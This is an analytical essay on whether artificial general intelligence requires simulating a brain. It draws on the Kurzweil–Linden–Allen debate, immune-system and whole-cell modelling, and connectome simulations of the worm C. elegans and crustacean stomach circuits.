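# Is artificial general intelligence as hard as simulating a brain? The argument from biology and neuroscience

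## What the argument says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks humans can do, at about human level. Some biologists and neuroscientists think AGI is far off because researchers cannot yet build a faithful computer model of an immune system, a worm's nervous system or a brain. Their argument also depends on a claim about what intelligence requires, and people who agree on the biology often disagree about that claim.

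### Neurons and artificial networks

The brain has two broad kinds of cell, neurons and glia, and many billions of each, according to National Geographic. A neuron receives signals through its branches (dendrites) and sends its own signal down a fibre (the axon). That signal is a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. One spike looks much like the next, so most of the information lies in when and how often a neuron fires. A synapse is the junction where an axon meets another cell. When a spike arrives there, the axon usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and most neuroscientists think memory depends heavily on these changes.

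An artificial neural network reproduces only the outline of how biological neurons work. Each unit holds a number. To calculate it, the program multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the total: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The large language models behind chatbots are networks of this kind, with billions of weights but no spikes or chemistry.

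### Simulation, emulation and functional replacement

A simulation is a running computer model that predicts how a system behaves over time, at any level of detail. An engineer could simulate a gull with a few equations for lift, drag and weight and predict its path fairly well. An emulation is a simulation that also reproduces the system's internal causal dynamics at a stated level of biological detail. An emulated gull would have to follow the right path because its model muscles contracted and its model feathers bent as a gull's do. A functional replacement does the same job through a different mechanism, without modelling the biological one. An aeroplane is a functional replacement for a gull because it flies, but it doesn't predict anything about gulls.

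Usage of the word "simulation" varies. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve it for a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal processes. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one, because the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would find the memory or report that it had none.

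The "stated level of detail" in the definition of emulation can vary widely. A modeller can treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or can write equations for the channels that let charged atoms through its membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the level needed for a faithful emulation as an open empirical question. They also note that a model can have the right kind of internal structure to count as an emulation but still be a poor one because it predicts the real brain badly.

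### The three premises

The argument, with its steps in order, goes like this:

1. Evolved systems resist simulation even when scientists know their parts.
2. The brain is at least as hard as those systems.
3. AGI requires copying or understanding the brain, or something equally intricate.

Conclusion: AGI is far off.

If the first two premises are true, they support the conclusion that nobody will emulate a brain soon. The conclusion about AI also requires the third premise, that there is no other way to build intelligence, or at least none much simpler than emulating a brain. Immunologists and neuroscientists can speak with authority on the first two premises. They have much less authority on the third, because what other routes to intelligence exist is a question outside biology.

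The argument also has an unstated step about speed. Getting from the fact that biologists cannot simulate a system today to the conclusion "far off" requires an estimate of how much work remains and how fast it is going.

Some people draw the stronger conclusion from similar material that AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue this on the ground that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that produces intelligence. The claim that AGI is impossible needs different support from the claim that it is far off, which faster progress could overturn. Even a very long record of slow progress could not show that AGI is impossible.

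Another argument that AGI is far off relies on forecasters' poor record and uses hardly any biology. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* calls AGI an "infinitely renewable prediction" and cites the computing pioneer Claude Shannon, who in 1961 expected something close to science-fiction robots within 10 to 15 years. This record may be a fair reason for caution, but it does not bear on any of the three premises.

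### Kurzweil's forecast and Linden's reply

Much of the published debate began as a response to an optimistic forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century, in large part because of brain science. Computers, microscopes, brain scanners and DNA sequencers were all improving exponentially, and he expected knowledge of the brain to keep pace. He thought engineers would build the brain's methods into software and later scan individual brains finely enough to "upload" a person's memories and personality to a computer.

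David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, agreed with much of this in *The Singularity is Far* (2011). He accepted that the mind resides in the nervous system and that the tools were improving exponentially. He disagreed with Kurzweil about the step from data to insight, arguing that data about the brain grow exponentially while understanding grows along a "stubbornly linear trajectory".

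Linden's main example was the human genome. Sequencing had become much faster and cheaper, and the finished sequence was useful. Biologists learned from it, for instance, that humans have fewer genes than they had predicted, with more complex regulation. But nobody could tell from it how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn. Insights of that depth, such as the discovery that chemical tags on DNA can silence genes, came mostly from slow, small-scale work. Linden thought neuroscience was going the same way. The Allen Brain Atlas shows where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, and he called it a wonderful tool that had produced few "Eureka!" moments.

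He also had a more practical objection. Kurzweil's plan relied on robots seven microns across that would travel through the brain and take measurements. Brain cells sit so close together that Linden compared moving a robot between them to driving a car through a multi-storey lot of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with working cables filling the gaps.

Linden gave examples of slow progress in understanding the brain but did not measure it, and there is no agreed unit for doing so. His word "linear" is therefore an impression, though it draws on 28 years in the field. The bigger limitation for AGI is that he was writing about nanobots and uploading, and did not discuss whether a machine could be intelligent without either. He also expected science to solve the brain's mysteries eventually. His essay is evidence for the first two premises, but an argument against AGI also needs the third, which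 the essay does not supply.

The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He deferred to Linden on brain science and agreed that Kurzweil seemed too optimistic, but he asked for Linden's own numerical estimate. If neuroscience were 20% of the way to its goal and covered another 5% each decade, for example, the remainder would take 160 years. Hanson also distinguished emulating a brain from understanding it, which Linden had conflated. He argued that emulation requires good models of how each cell's output and internal state respond to its inputs, but not knowledge of how billions of connected cells produce perception or decisions.

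If Hanson is right, emulation requires something narrower than understanding the whole brain, so slow progress toward that understanding is weak evidence about how long emulation will take. But the narrower task has also turned out to be hard. Fourteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed inferring a neuron circuit's function from its structure as an unsolved problem, and reported that passive recordings of brain activity often cannot determine a model's parameters.

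### Allen's argument

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. By "singularity" they meant the point at which ever-smarter machines outrun all human capabilities, which Kurzweil had placed around 2045. Their essay comes closest to stating the whole argument, third premise included. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks it into steps, which in condensed form are:

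1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, or a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent to a brain that they have created from scratch. *(This step is the third premise.)*
3. The understanding is unlikely to come by 2045. Science has only scraped the surface of human cognition, its advances are irregular, and each level of detail leads to a more complicated one.
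4. Duplication is unlikely by 2045. Even with good scans, modellers would need to know how the scanned parts behave, and they know little about that.
5. An equivalent from scratch is unlikely by 2045. AI research appears to be far from one and does not appear to be speeding up.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves called the difficulty in step 3 the "complexity brake". In their essay, excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*, they say that as scientists study natural systems more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. That is close to the first premise. The second appears in a passage that Arnold Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*. There Allen and Greaves contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where they say evolution has shaped every structure over millions of years to do a particular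 thing.

To illustrate the problem in step 4, they argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* picked up. The analogy makes a good point about duplication but gives much less support to step 5, because people who want to fly can build an aeroplane without simulating a bird.

Most of the dispute is about how to read step 2, whose last option is very broad. If "equivalent to a brain" only means "able to do what a brain does", step 2 is true more or less by definition. The argument then rests on step 5, a judgement about the state of AI research in 2011, a year before deep neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition. If the phrase means "as intricate as a brain", step 2 is a substantive claim that needs its own defence.

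Allen and Greaves made a stronger claim than the one in the reconstruction. They wrote that advanced software of this kind "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011, a blog post with long extracts from both sides). Read strictly, this rules out building such software from scratch and leaves only the route through cognitive science and neuroscience. The stricter reading makes the complexity brake matter far more, but it is also easier to refute, since a single highly capable system built without such an understanding would count against it.

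AI Impacts thought the essay gave too little support for its claims about the pace of progress, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. To judge whether progress is too slow to meet a given date, one would need comparable measures of how far brain science and AI have come and how fast each is moving. Hanson had asked Linden for much the same measures.

Kurzweil (2011) answered within about a week in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was playing on. His most interesting counterargument among the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* is that the brain's 100 trillion or so connections must come from a much smaller number of patterns, repeated many times over. If every circuit in the brain had its own unique design, the design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. By Kurzweil's count, the genome carries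 only tens of millions of bytes of design information, and the brain's design cannot contain more than the genome does.

This is evidence against the idea that every structure needs its own separate explanation, but it is weaker evidence about how hard the brain is to understand. Kurzweil granted that experience adds a significant amount of information to the design. Linden's genome example also counts against Kurzweil, because biologists have had the whole compact description for years and still cannot work out from it how the body, or the brain, comes to work as it does.

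Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He hoped to find biologically inspired methods that would speed up AI research, and he remarked that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". Although he is the forecaster best known for tying AI to brain science, in this reply he treated that science as a help to AI and did not accept the strict form of the third premise.

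### Worms, bodies and immune systems

Later writers have kept parts of the argument and changed others. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a complete wiring map. According to the paper, simulated worms still could not crawl or eat after more than a decade of work by the OpenWorm project. (By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could point to worm models that reproduce specific behaviours.) The 2023 paper explicitly denies that AGI will come from simulating brains, but it treats the worm as a sign that "something's missing on the algorithm side". This link between biology and AI is looser than Allen's, and it leaves open what is missing and whether AI needs it.

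At the other extreme, *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that giving a machine the full experience of being immersed in the physical world, including the feeling in the chest that people call heartbreak, would require a complete physical copy of a human being, central nervous system included. This requirement goes beyond AGI, which concerns the tasks a system can do, not what it feels while doing them.

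The version of the argument that starts from the immune system seems to have no founding text. Its reasoning is that biologists know a great deal about the immune system's cells and molecules but still cannot simulate the whole, that the brain looks at least as complicated, and that a machine with the brain's abilities must therefore be a long way off. Immunologists have compared the two systems for decades, for reasons unrelated to forecasting AI. Niels Jerne, who proposed that the immune system works as a network, stressed its similarity to the brain, and *An Improved Version of the Symmetrical Immune Network Theory* (2010) points out that both can hold memories for years. *Immune Network* describes both as adaptive systems that learn at different speeds, the brain in seconds to hours and the immune system in hours to days. The 2010 paper even models both with the same differential equation.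 If that were even roughly right, the similarity would give as much reason to hope for simple models of the brain as to despair of them.

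## The immune system as a test of what can be simulated

The immune system looks like a good example of the first premise, that evolved systems are hard to simulate even when scientists know their parts. Nobody has a model that can predict how a particular person's immune system will respond to whatever it encounters. How far this supports the premise depends on why the prediction is difficult.

### What a simulation would have to contain

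The immune system is spread through the whole body. Its cells travel in blood and lymph, stop in the lymph nodes, spleen, bone marrow, thymus, gut and skin, and gather wherever tissue is injured or infected. The immunologist Irun Cohen (2006) writes in *Immune System Computation and the Immunological Homunculus* that there are at least several dozen cell types. Each type has its own receptors (proteins that bind particular molecules) and releases its own signals. A single cell carries thousands of receptors, some of which pick up signals from other immune cells. Each cell therefore reacts to the body and to other immune cells' reactions, so a modeller can't study the cells one at a time and add up the results.

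Two families of immune cell, B cells and T cells, make the immune system harder to simulate because they build new receptors during a person's life. Each of these cells, called lymphocytes, carries one kind of new receptor. *The Immune System and Other Cognitive Systems* (Hershberg and Efroni, 2001) gives the number of possible receptors as about 10¹¹ for B cells and 10¹⁶ for T cells. A mouse has only about 10⁸ cells of each family, so at any moment it can carry at most one in a hundred million of the possible T-cell receptors. A rat that carried every possible receptor would need a spleen 70 times the size of its body.

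An animal's immune receptors depend partly on chance and partly on what it has been exposed to. According to Cohen, even identical twins have different immune systems. A generic model, however good, would not contain a particular person's receptors, so someone would have to measure them.

The range of timescales also makes the immune system harder to simulate. Chemical signals inside a cell can change within seconds, a population of lymphocytes takes days to grow, and some immune memories last for decades. A simulation that advanced one second at a time would need nearly a billion steps to cover thirty years.

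### Clonal selection as a way of learning

The standard account of how lymphocytes adapt is the clonal selection theory, which the Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed in the 1950s. In outline:

1. Each developing lymphocyte assembles a receptor gene from segments that it picks more or less at random from inherited pools. It does this before it has met any microbe.
2. New cells meet the body's own molecules, and most of those that bind them too strongly die.
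3. When a microbe enters the body, its molecules bind to the few lymphocytes whose receptors happen to fit. The binding activates those cells, usually with the help of signals from other immune cells.
4. The activated cells divide again and again. Their descendants, called a clone, inherit the same receptor. In B cells the receptor genes also mutate during this stage, and the variants that bind best tend to multiply most.
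5. Many cells in the clone turn into working cells, such as the plasma cells that release antibodies. Most of these die after the infection.
6. Some survive as memory cells. If the microbe returns, the response starts from a larger and better-matched population, so it is faster and stronger.

This is learning by trial and selection. The microbe determines which existing cells multiply but does not shape their receptors, and the body's record of the infection consists largely of the resulting changes in cell numbers. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman later applied the same model to the brain, proposing that experience strengthens some groups of connected neurons and eliminates synapses that get little use.

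Cohen's own comparison with the brain starts from his view that clonal selection theory focuses too much on single cells and defence, and so misses much of what the immune system does. Immune cells also help to heal wounds, repair bones, clear away dead cells and keep gut bacteria in check. Each job requires the same kinds of cell to be deployed differently, and no single cell can detect the whole situation. In Cohen's account, the cells arrive at a response by continually adjusting to one another. He calls this computation because it turns information about the state of the body into a healing response.

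Cohen also argues that the immune system, like the brain, holds a reduced picture of the body. Neurologists call the brain's map of the body a "homunculus". Cohen's "immunological homunculus" is the set of body molecules around which the immune system organises its receptors, including proteins that cells make under stress. In a related argument, Hershberg and Efroni call a system cognitive if its sensitivities take their final form only through contact with the environment. Vision and language meet this test, and in their view so does immunity.

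These similarities only loosely support the second premise, that the brain is at least as hard to simulate as the immune system. Two systems that learn can still differ a lot in how hard they are to model. Immune cells move around and meet largely by chance, so a modeller can often treat them as populations and work with averages. That shortcut is riskier in a brain, where it matters which neuron connects to which. But other features can make the immune system harder to model, since lymphocytes multiply, die and alter some of their own genes, while neurons mostly stay in place.

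Cohen still wanted computer scientists to build a model of the organism that kept its essential features and was simple enough to understand. The largest challenge he set them was a detailed, realistic model of the body and its immune system together.

### Models of immune responses

Modellers have mostly used two methods, differential equations and agent-based models. Differential equations track quantities such as the number of infected cells. A typical one is dV/dt = pI − cV. The amount of virus V rises as each of I infected cells releases new particles at rate p, and falls as the body clears them at rate c. With two more equations, for healthy and infected cells, this makes a basic model of an infection. In an agent-based model, every simulated cell has a position and follows rules, such as moving towards a signal or dividing after its receptor binds. These models can show how cells cluster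 in a tissue, which averages don't show, but they need more computing and more assumptions.

Laboratories have used these methods to build many models of parts of the immune response. *Building digital twins of the human immune system* (Laubenbacher, Niarakis and colleagues, 2022) cites models of the gut, of transplanted organs, of viral infection in lung tissue, and of granulomas, the clumps of immune cells that form around tuberculosis bacteria. Each laboratory built its model for its own purpose, and combining the models is a large task in itself.

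Laubenbacher and colleagues set out a plan for building an immune "digital twin", a model that doctors fit to one patient and keep updating with new measurements. Engineers already run digital twins of jet engines during flight and look for problems when an engine behaves differently from the prediction. Medicine has a few simpler examples, including twins of the heart and the "artificial pancreas" that helps people with type 1 diabetes manage their insulin.

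The plan has four stages. The builders first choose a specific use, such as clearing a virus without dangerous inflammation, and make a general model with only the components it requires. They then fit the model to a patient. Next they test it under many conditions and estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Finally, they keep collecting data, partly because the patient keeps changing. Laubenbacher and colleagues allowed seven years for the project: two for planning, three for building a prototype and two for trials in patients. They compared its cost and complexity to those of the US Cancer Moonshot, a seven-year, $1.8 billion research programme.

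Their paper offers some support to both sides of the argument. It calls the technology "within our reach", but also says that twins approaching industrial standards of accuracy will need major new discoveries, and that doctors currently have no feasible way to make many of the measurements on a patient. Even the optimistic version is far from a simulation of the whole immune system, since the first stage is partly about choosing what to leave out.

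In 2024 Laubenbacher and colleagues published a meeting report, *Forum on immune digital twins*, and a paper on use cases, *Toward mechanistic medical digital twins*. *Immune digital twins for complex human pathologies* (2024), by Niarakis, Laubenbacher and colleagues, reviewed the applications and limitations. A 2026 review, *AI-driven discovery in protein science for immunology and infectious disease research*, still describes immune digital twins as "emerging". So the immune system fits the first premise so far, at least for any model meant to be both complete and personal.

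### Whole-cell models

The premise is less well supported for single cells. A whole-cell model is meant to include the function of every gene and molecule in a cell. Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with one of the smallest known genomes. It has 525 genes, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*.

*Multi-scale models of whole cells* (Georgouli, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Karr team's cell model works. The team divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as metabolism and copying DNA, and used whatever mathematics suited each one. The program runs all 28 separately for a short interval, typically one second of the cell's life. It then combines their effects on 16 shared variables that describe the cell's state, and starts the next interval from the new values. The model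 has 1,900 parameters from more than 900 publications, and one cell cycle took about a day to compute.

The team simulated 128 cells. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that the results agreed with experimental data on the cell's doubling time, composition and gene activity. A later study compared predicted and measured growth for strains that each lacked one gene. Where the two disagreed, the researchers worked out what reaction rates certain enzymes would need to have. Laboratory measurements confirmed the new values, some of which differed from the published ones by as much as four orders of magnitude. This was a success for the model, but it also showed how poor some of its input data were. According to Georgouli and colleagues, experimental measurements supplied less than 30% of the model's parameters.

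Models of larger cells have larger gaps. A model of the gut bacterium *E. coli* has more than 19,000 parameters, all from measurements, but covers only 1,214 genes, a little over 40% of those whose function biologists know well. When its builders combined the published data, they found that the recorded speeds of two essential kinds of molecular machine were too low to produce the growth other laboratories had measured. A yeast model includes all 6,447 genes, but some of its parameters come from other organisms. When it labels a gene essential, it is right 70% of the time, compared with 28% for the simpler model it was based on.

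The most detailed result so far came in March 2026, when Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues published *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*. They simulated JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute had reduced to 493 genes. Their model follows molecules through a three-dimensional cell as it grows, copies its chromosome and divides, whereas Karr's model did not give molecules realistic positions in space.

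The cell's cycle lasts 105 minutes. Computing it takes four to six days on two graphics processors, one of them used only for the chromosome, so the simulation runs roughly 55 to 80 times slower than the cell. In *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, where the team works, called it the most detailed simulation yet of a living cell's life cycle. Across 50 simulated cells, which took about 15,000 processor-hours, the average cycle came within two minutes of the real one. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that the model also got the number of ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) right and roughly matched how a dividing cell shares out its proteins.

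*Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) notes that the researchers repeatedly checked the simulation against experiments and refined it, so the close match behind the two-minute figure is partly a result of fitting. The model also averages over the motion of individual molecules and does not follow atoms. Nobody knows how this bacterium pulls its two copies of the chromosome apart, so the modellers added an artificial force to push them apart.

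That patch matters for the first premise, which is about systems whose parts scientists already know. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when the Venter Institute published the minimal cell's immediate predecessor, biologists could not give a specific function to 149 of its genes, about 31% of the genome. Later work identified many of those functions. Once biologists knew most of the parts and had measured how fast they work, a reasonably faithful model followed, which suggests that missing knowledge was a large part of what made this cell hard to simulate. The premise is therefore too strong as a general statement, though a skeptic can fairly reply that researchers chose this cell because it was the easiest one available.

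Simulating an immune system would take far more computing than simulating one bacterium. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and is much larger than a bacterium. Even if each of a mouse's 10⁸ T cells took no more computing than JCVI-syn3A, about 300 processor-hours, simulating them all for 105 minutes would take some 30 billion processor-hours, or more than three million years on one processor. This is why modellers of immunity use only a few rules per cell, and they must work out which details they can safely drop.

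### Virtual cells and simple baselines

Some researchers have tried to predict how cells behave without simulating the underlying mechanisms. Their "virtual cells" are neural networks trained on measurements of gene activity, often from millions of individual cells. If such a network has learned enough about how genes affect one another, it should predict what happens when an experimenter switches a gene on or off.

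Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used seven deep-learning models, including five "foundation models" that had learned general patterns from large collections of cells. The first test used data from experiments that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of human cancer cells. The models were trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then had to predict the effects of the other half.

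The main competitor was almost embarrassingly simple. To predict the effect of changing genes A and B together, it added their separate effects:

predicted activity = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − activity with neither changed

The formula uses gene activity on a logarithmic scale and ignores any interaction between the two genes, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors. None of the models was better than a second baseline, which always predicted no change, at finding the gene pairs whose joint effect was surprising.

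In another test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene when their training data had no examples of that gene being changed. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training examples. A linear model first trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line performed best. Data from experiments that altered cells helped more than large collections of measurements from undisturbed cells.

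Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but others found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as three well-known methods on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a stimulus.

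*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) notes that the foundation models do better on some measures in newer comparisons, and concludes that "the jury is still out". For now, though, the earlier results are good evidence against assuming that enough data and a large network will always get around a biological system's complexity.

### Modelling a system and doing its job

Even if the immune system is hard to simulate, the argument about AGI also depends on the assumption that if a system is hard to model, doing what it does is hard too. There are three reasons to doubt this, some stronger than others.

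A doctor treating an infection needs to predict what the patient's immune system will do, including any mistakes, so a model that fought infections very well in some other way would be no use. AGI has to be competent, but it doesn't have to reproduce any particular person's memories, habits or errors. Building it therefore doesn't require anything like the measurements that make a digital twin so hard to personalise.

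This removes one source of difficulty but leaves open how hard the competence itself is to build. Vaccines and antibiotics help the immune system, but nobody has built a machine that could do its whole job in a patient. That may be because such a machine would have to work at molecular scale inside a living body, which AGI would not have to do. Still, an opponent of the argument can't cite immunity as a case where engineers found an easy way to do what a biological system does.

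Clonal selection is a better counterexample, because programmers can run it without simulating an immune system. In 2000 the engineers Leandro de Castro and Fernando Von Zuben published an algorithm based on it, which they later named CLONALG. The code can fit on about a page. The algorithm starts with random candidate solutions to a problem and scores each one. It copies the best, making more copies of those with higher scores, and changes the copies at random, with smaller changes to copies of better candidates. It then keeps the improvements, replaces some of the worst candidates with new random ones, and repeats.

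A learning procedure can thus be much simpler than both the system that evolved to carry it out and what that system learns. People found the immune system's procedure and put it to use without being able to simulate the whole immune system. If the brain also learns through a fairly compact procedure, failure to simulate the brain would be weak evidence that we can't find that procedure.

In CLONALG, the programmer supplies the score used to rank candidate solutions. A real immune system has to work out whether a molecule is dangerous, and how to respond, without being told. CLONALG leaves out this collective judgement, which, if Cohen is right, is most of what makes the immune system intelligent. Biologists also had to discover clonal selection before engineers could borrow it, which is a reason to study natural systems, even if it doesn't show that engineers must copy them.

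AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is the most impressive of the three cases. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. One way to predict the shape is to simulate the forces between the atoms step by step as the chain folds, but this takes enormous amounts of computing for all but small, fast-folding proteins. AlphaFold predicts the final shape from the amino acid sequence without simulating the folding. It learned to do this from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already determined and from comparisons of related proteins across species. In a 2020 blind test on unpublished structures, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory results.

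Researchers can therefore sometimes predict the result of a process that is hard to simulate. However, AlphaFold gives little information about the path a protein takes as it folds, so researchers who want to know that path still need simulation or experiments. It also predicts only one kind of outcome, for molecules far simpler than a cell.

A skeptic can accept all this and answer that protein structure was an unusually favourable problem. Laboratories can determine where the atoms are, so anyone can measure how far off a prediction is, and there were decades of careful experimental results to learn from. Intelligence may have neither advantage, because there is no agreed measure of good judgement and no archive of correct answers to unsolved problems. The virtual-cell results make this answer more persuasive. Those models applied similar machine-learning methods to a biological problem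 with noisier data and disputed measures of success, and simple arithmetic often matched or beat them.

I find this the best reply available to someone who holds the first premise, but it changes the argument.

The obstacle is now a shortage of suitable targets and data rather than the intricacy of evolved systems. The training target also doesn't have to be intelligence itself. Predicting the next word of a text is as easy to score as predicting a protein's shape, and there is far more text than there are solved structures. How much general competence a system can acquire that way is a question about AI systems, and immunology provides little evidence on it.

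## Small nervous systems that have been mapped but not reproduced

The immune system is an awkward test of the first premise because nobody has a complete list of its parts. Some small nervous systems are a fairer test, because researchers have traced every neuron in them and almost every connection, producing a map called a connectome. If knowing the parts were enough to reproduce a nervous system, these should be running on computers by now.

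### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is transparent, about a millimetre long, and has 302 neurons. These vary so little between worms that biologists can name each one and find it in another worm. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but that map was less complete than its reputation suggests. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, which researchers had previously filled by assuming, without good reason, that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

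In the 2010s the OpenWorm project tried to simulate the worm from the bottom up, combining its wiring map with models of the ion channels in its neurons' membranes and of the mechanics of its body. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), calls it the first simulation of its kind. In BAAIWorm, a newer model from Chinese researchers, the simulated body's movements during crawling affect what the worm senses, which changes its neural activity and so its next movement. Schons thinks both projects are remarkable given how little funding they had, but says the range of behaviour is still limited and often inaccurate.

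Even a model that crawled perfectly could be a poor model of the worm's nervous system, because its builders might have adjusted it until it crawled. A harder test is whether the model's neurons affect one another as real ones do. Nobody could run that test until recently, because those effects hadn't been measured across most of a worm's head.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues made the measurements and reported them in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they switched on one neuron and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of those pairs, 1,310 showed a reliable response by a strict statistical standard.

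The wiring map helped somewhat in predicting which neurons would respond to each other. Directly connected neurons were more likely to do so, and the chance fell as the number of steps between them rose. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, while some neurons responded strongly to others they are barely connected to on the map.

Signals can also travel by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues ran a simulation that included every path through the map. They set each connection's strength by its number of synapses, inferred from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits, and made standard assumptions about timing. They compared the predicted and measured responses using R², a score that equals 1 for a perfect match. The simulation scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons.

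### What the map leaves out

One difficulty is that a synapse's appearance isn't enough to determine what it does. Many neurons send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner. For example, the worm neuron AFD can inhibit its neighbour AIY, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also releases a small protein that excites AIY.

Randi and colleagues tested how much this mattered by fitting the connections' strengths and signs to their measurements, without adding any connections to the map. The match improved but stayed poor, so wrong strengths and signs could not fully explain the mismatch, at least within their simplified model.

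Some of the remaining discrepancy comes from signals that bypass synapses. Neurons can release molecules, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a suitable receptor. Worms with a mutation that disrupts this release matched the wiring map somewhat better than normal worms did. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. In the mutants, three types of neuron that should not respond to RID, according to the map, responded less or not at all.

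A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Biologists already knew that such signals adjust how excitable neurons are over long periods. In these experiments, the signals also activated other neurons within seconds, sometimes in less than a second, much as an ordinary synapse would.

One neuron's effect on another can also change. For many pairs of neurons, the size of the response varied between worms and between trials, and sometimes its sign did too. Recent experience and the animal's internal state probably account for some of this variation. Chemicals called neuromodulators can strengthen some connections and weaken others, so the same wiring can support several working circuits, and the map doesn't show which one is in use.

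These experiments have limits. The worms were held still, and the engineered strain moved at less than a fifth of normal speed even when free. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong, in which case a better simulation could get more out of the same map. Drifting signals may also matter less in large brains, where they must travel farther.

Still, when Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the measured responses instead of the wiring, it predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm better than any of the map-based methods they tried. The worm had therefore been hard to simulate in large part because nobody had collected the necessary information.

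### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Work on the stomachs of crabs and lobsters shows why it is risky to infer the strengths of connections from behaviour. A modeller might try this when the map doesn't contain the strengths, by testing values until the model does what the animal does.

A cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion sets the timing of a crustacean's stomach muscles. The crab's ganglion has 26 neurons, according to *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, and about a third of them form the core of a circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. Biologists know this circuit's wiring and can record directly from its cells, so it is about as favourable a case as neuroscience offers.

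Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simplified the lobster's version to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They chose five or six variants of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero up to the strongest that would make any difference. They simulated all 20,250,000 (5⁶ × 6⁴) resulting circuits.

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. The team then kept only those in which 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

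The successful circuits varied widely in their neurons and synapses. All 150 combinations of the model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with nearly identical rhythms whose displayed conductances all differ by at least a factor of three. Even among circuits that matched a chosen example to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses varied in strength across the full range.

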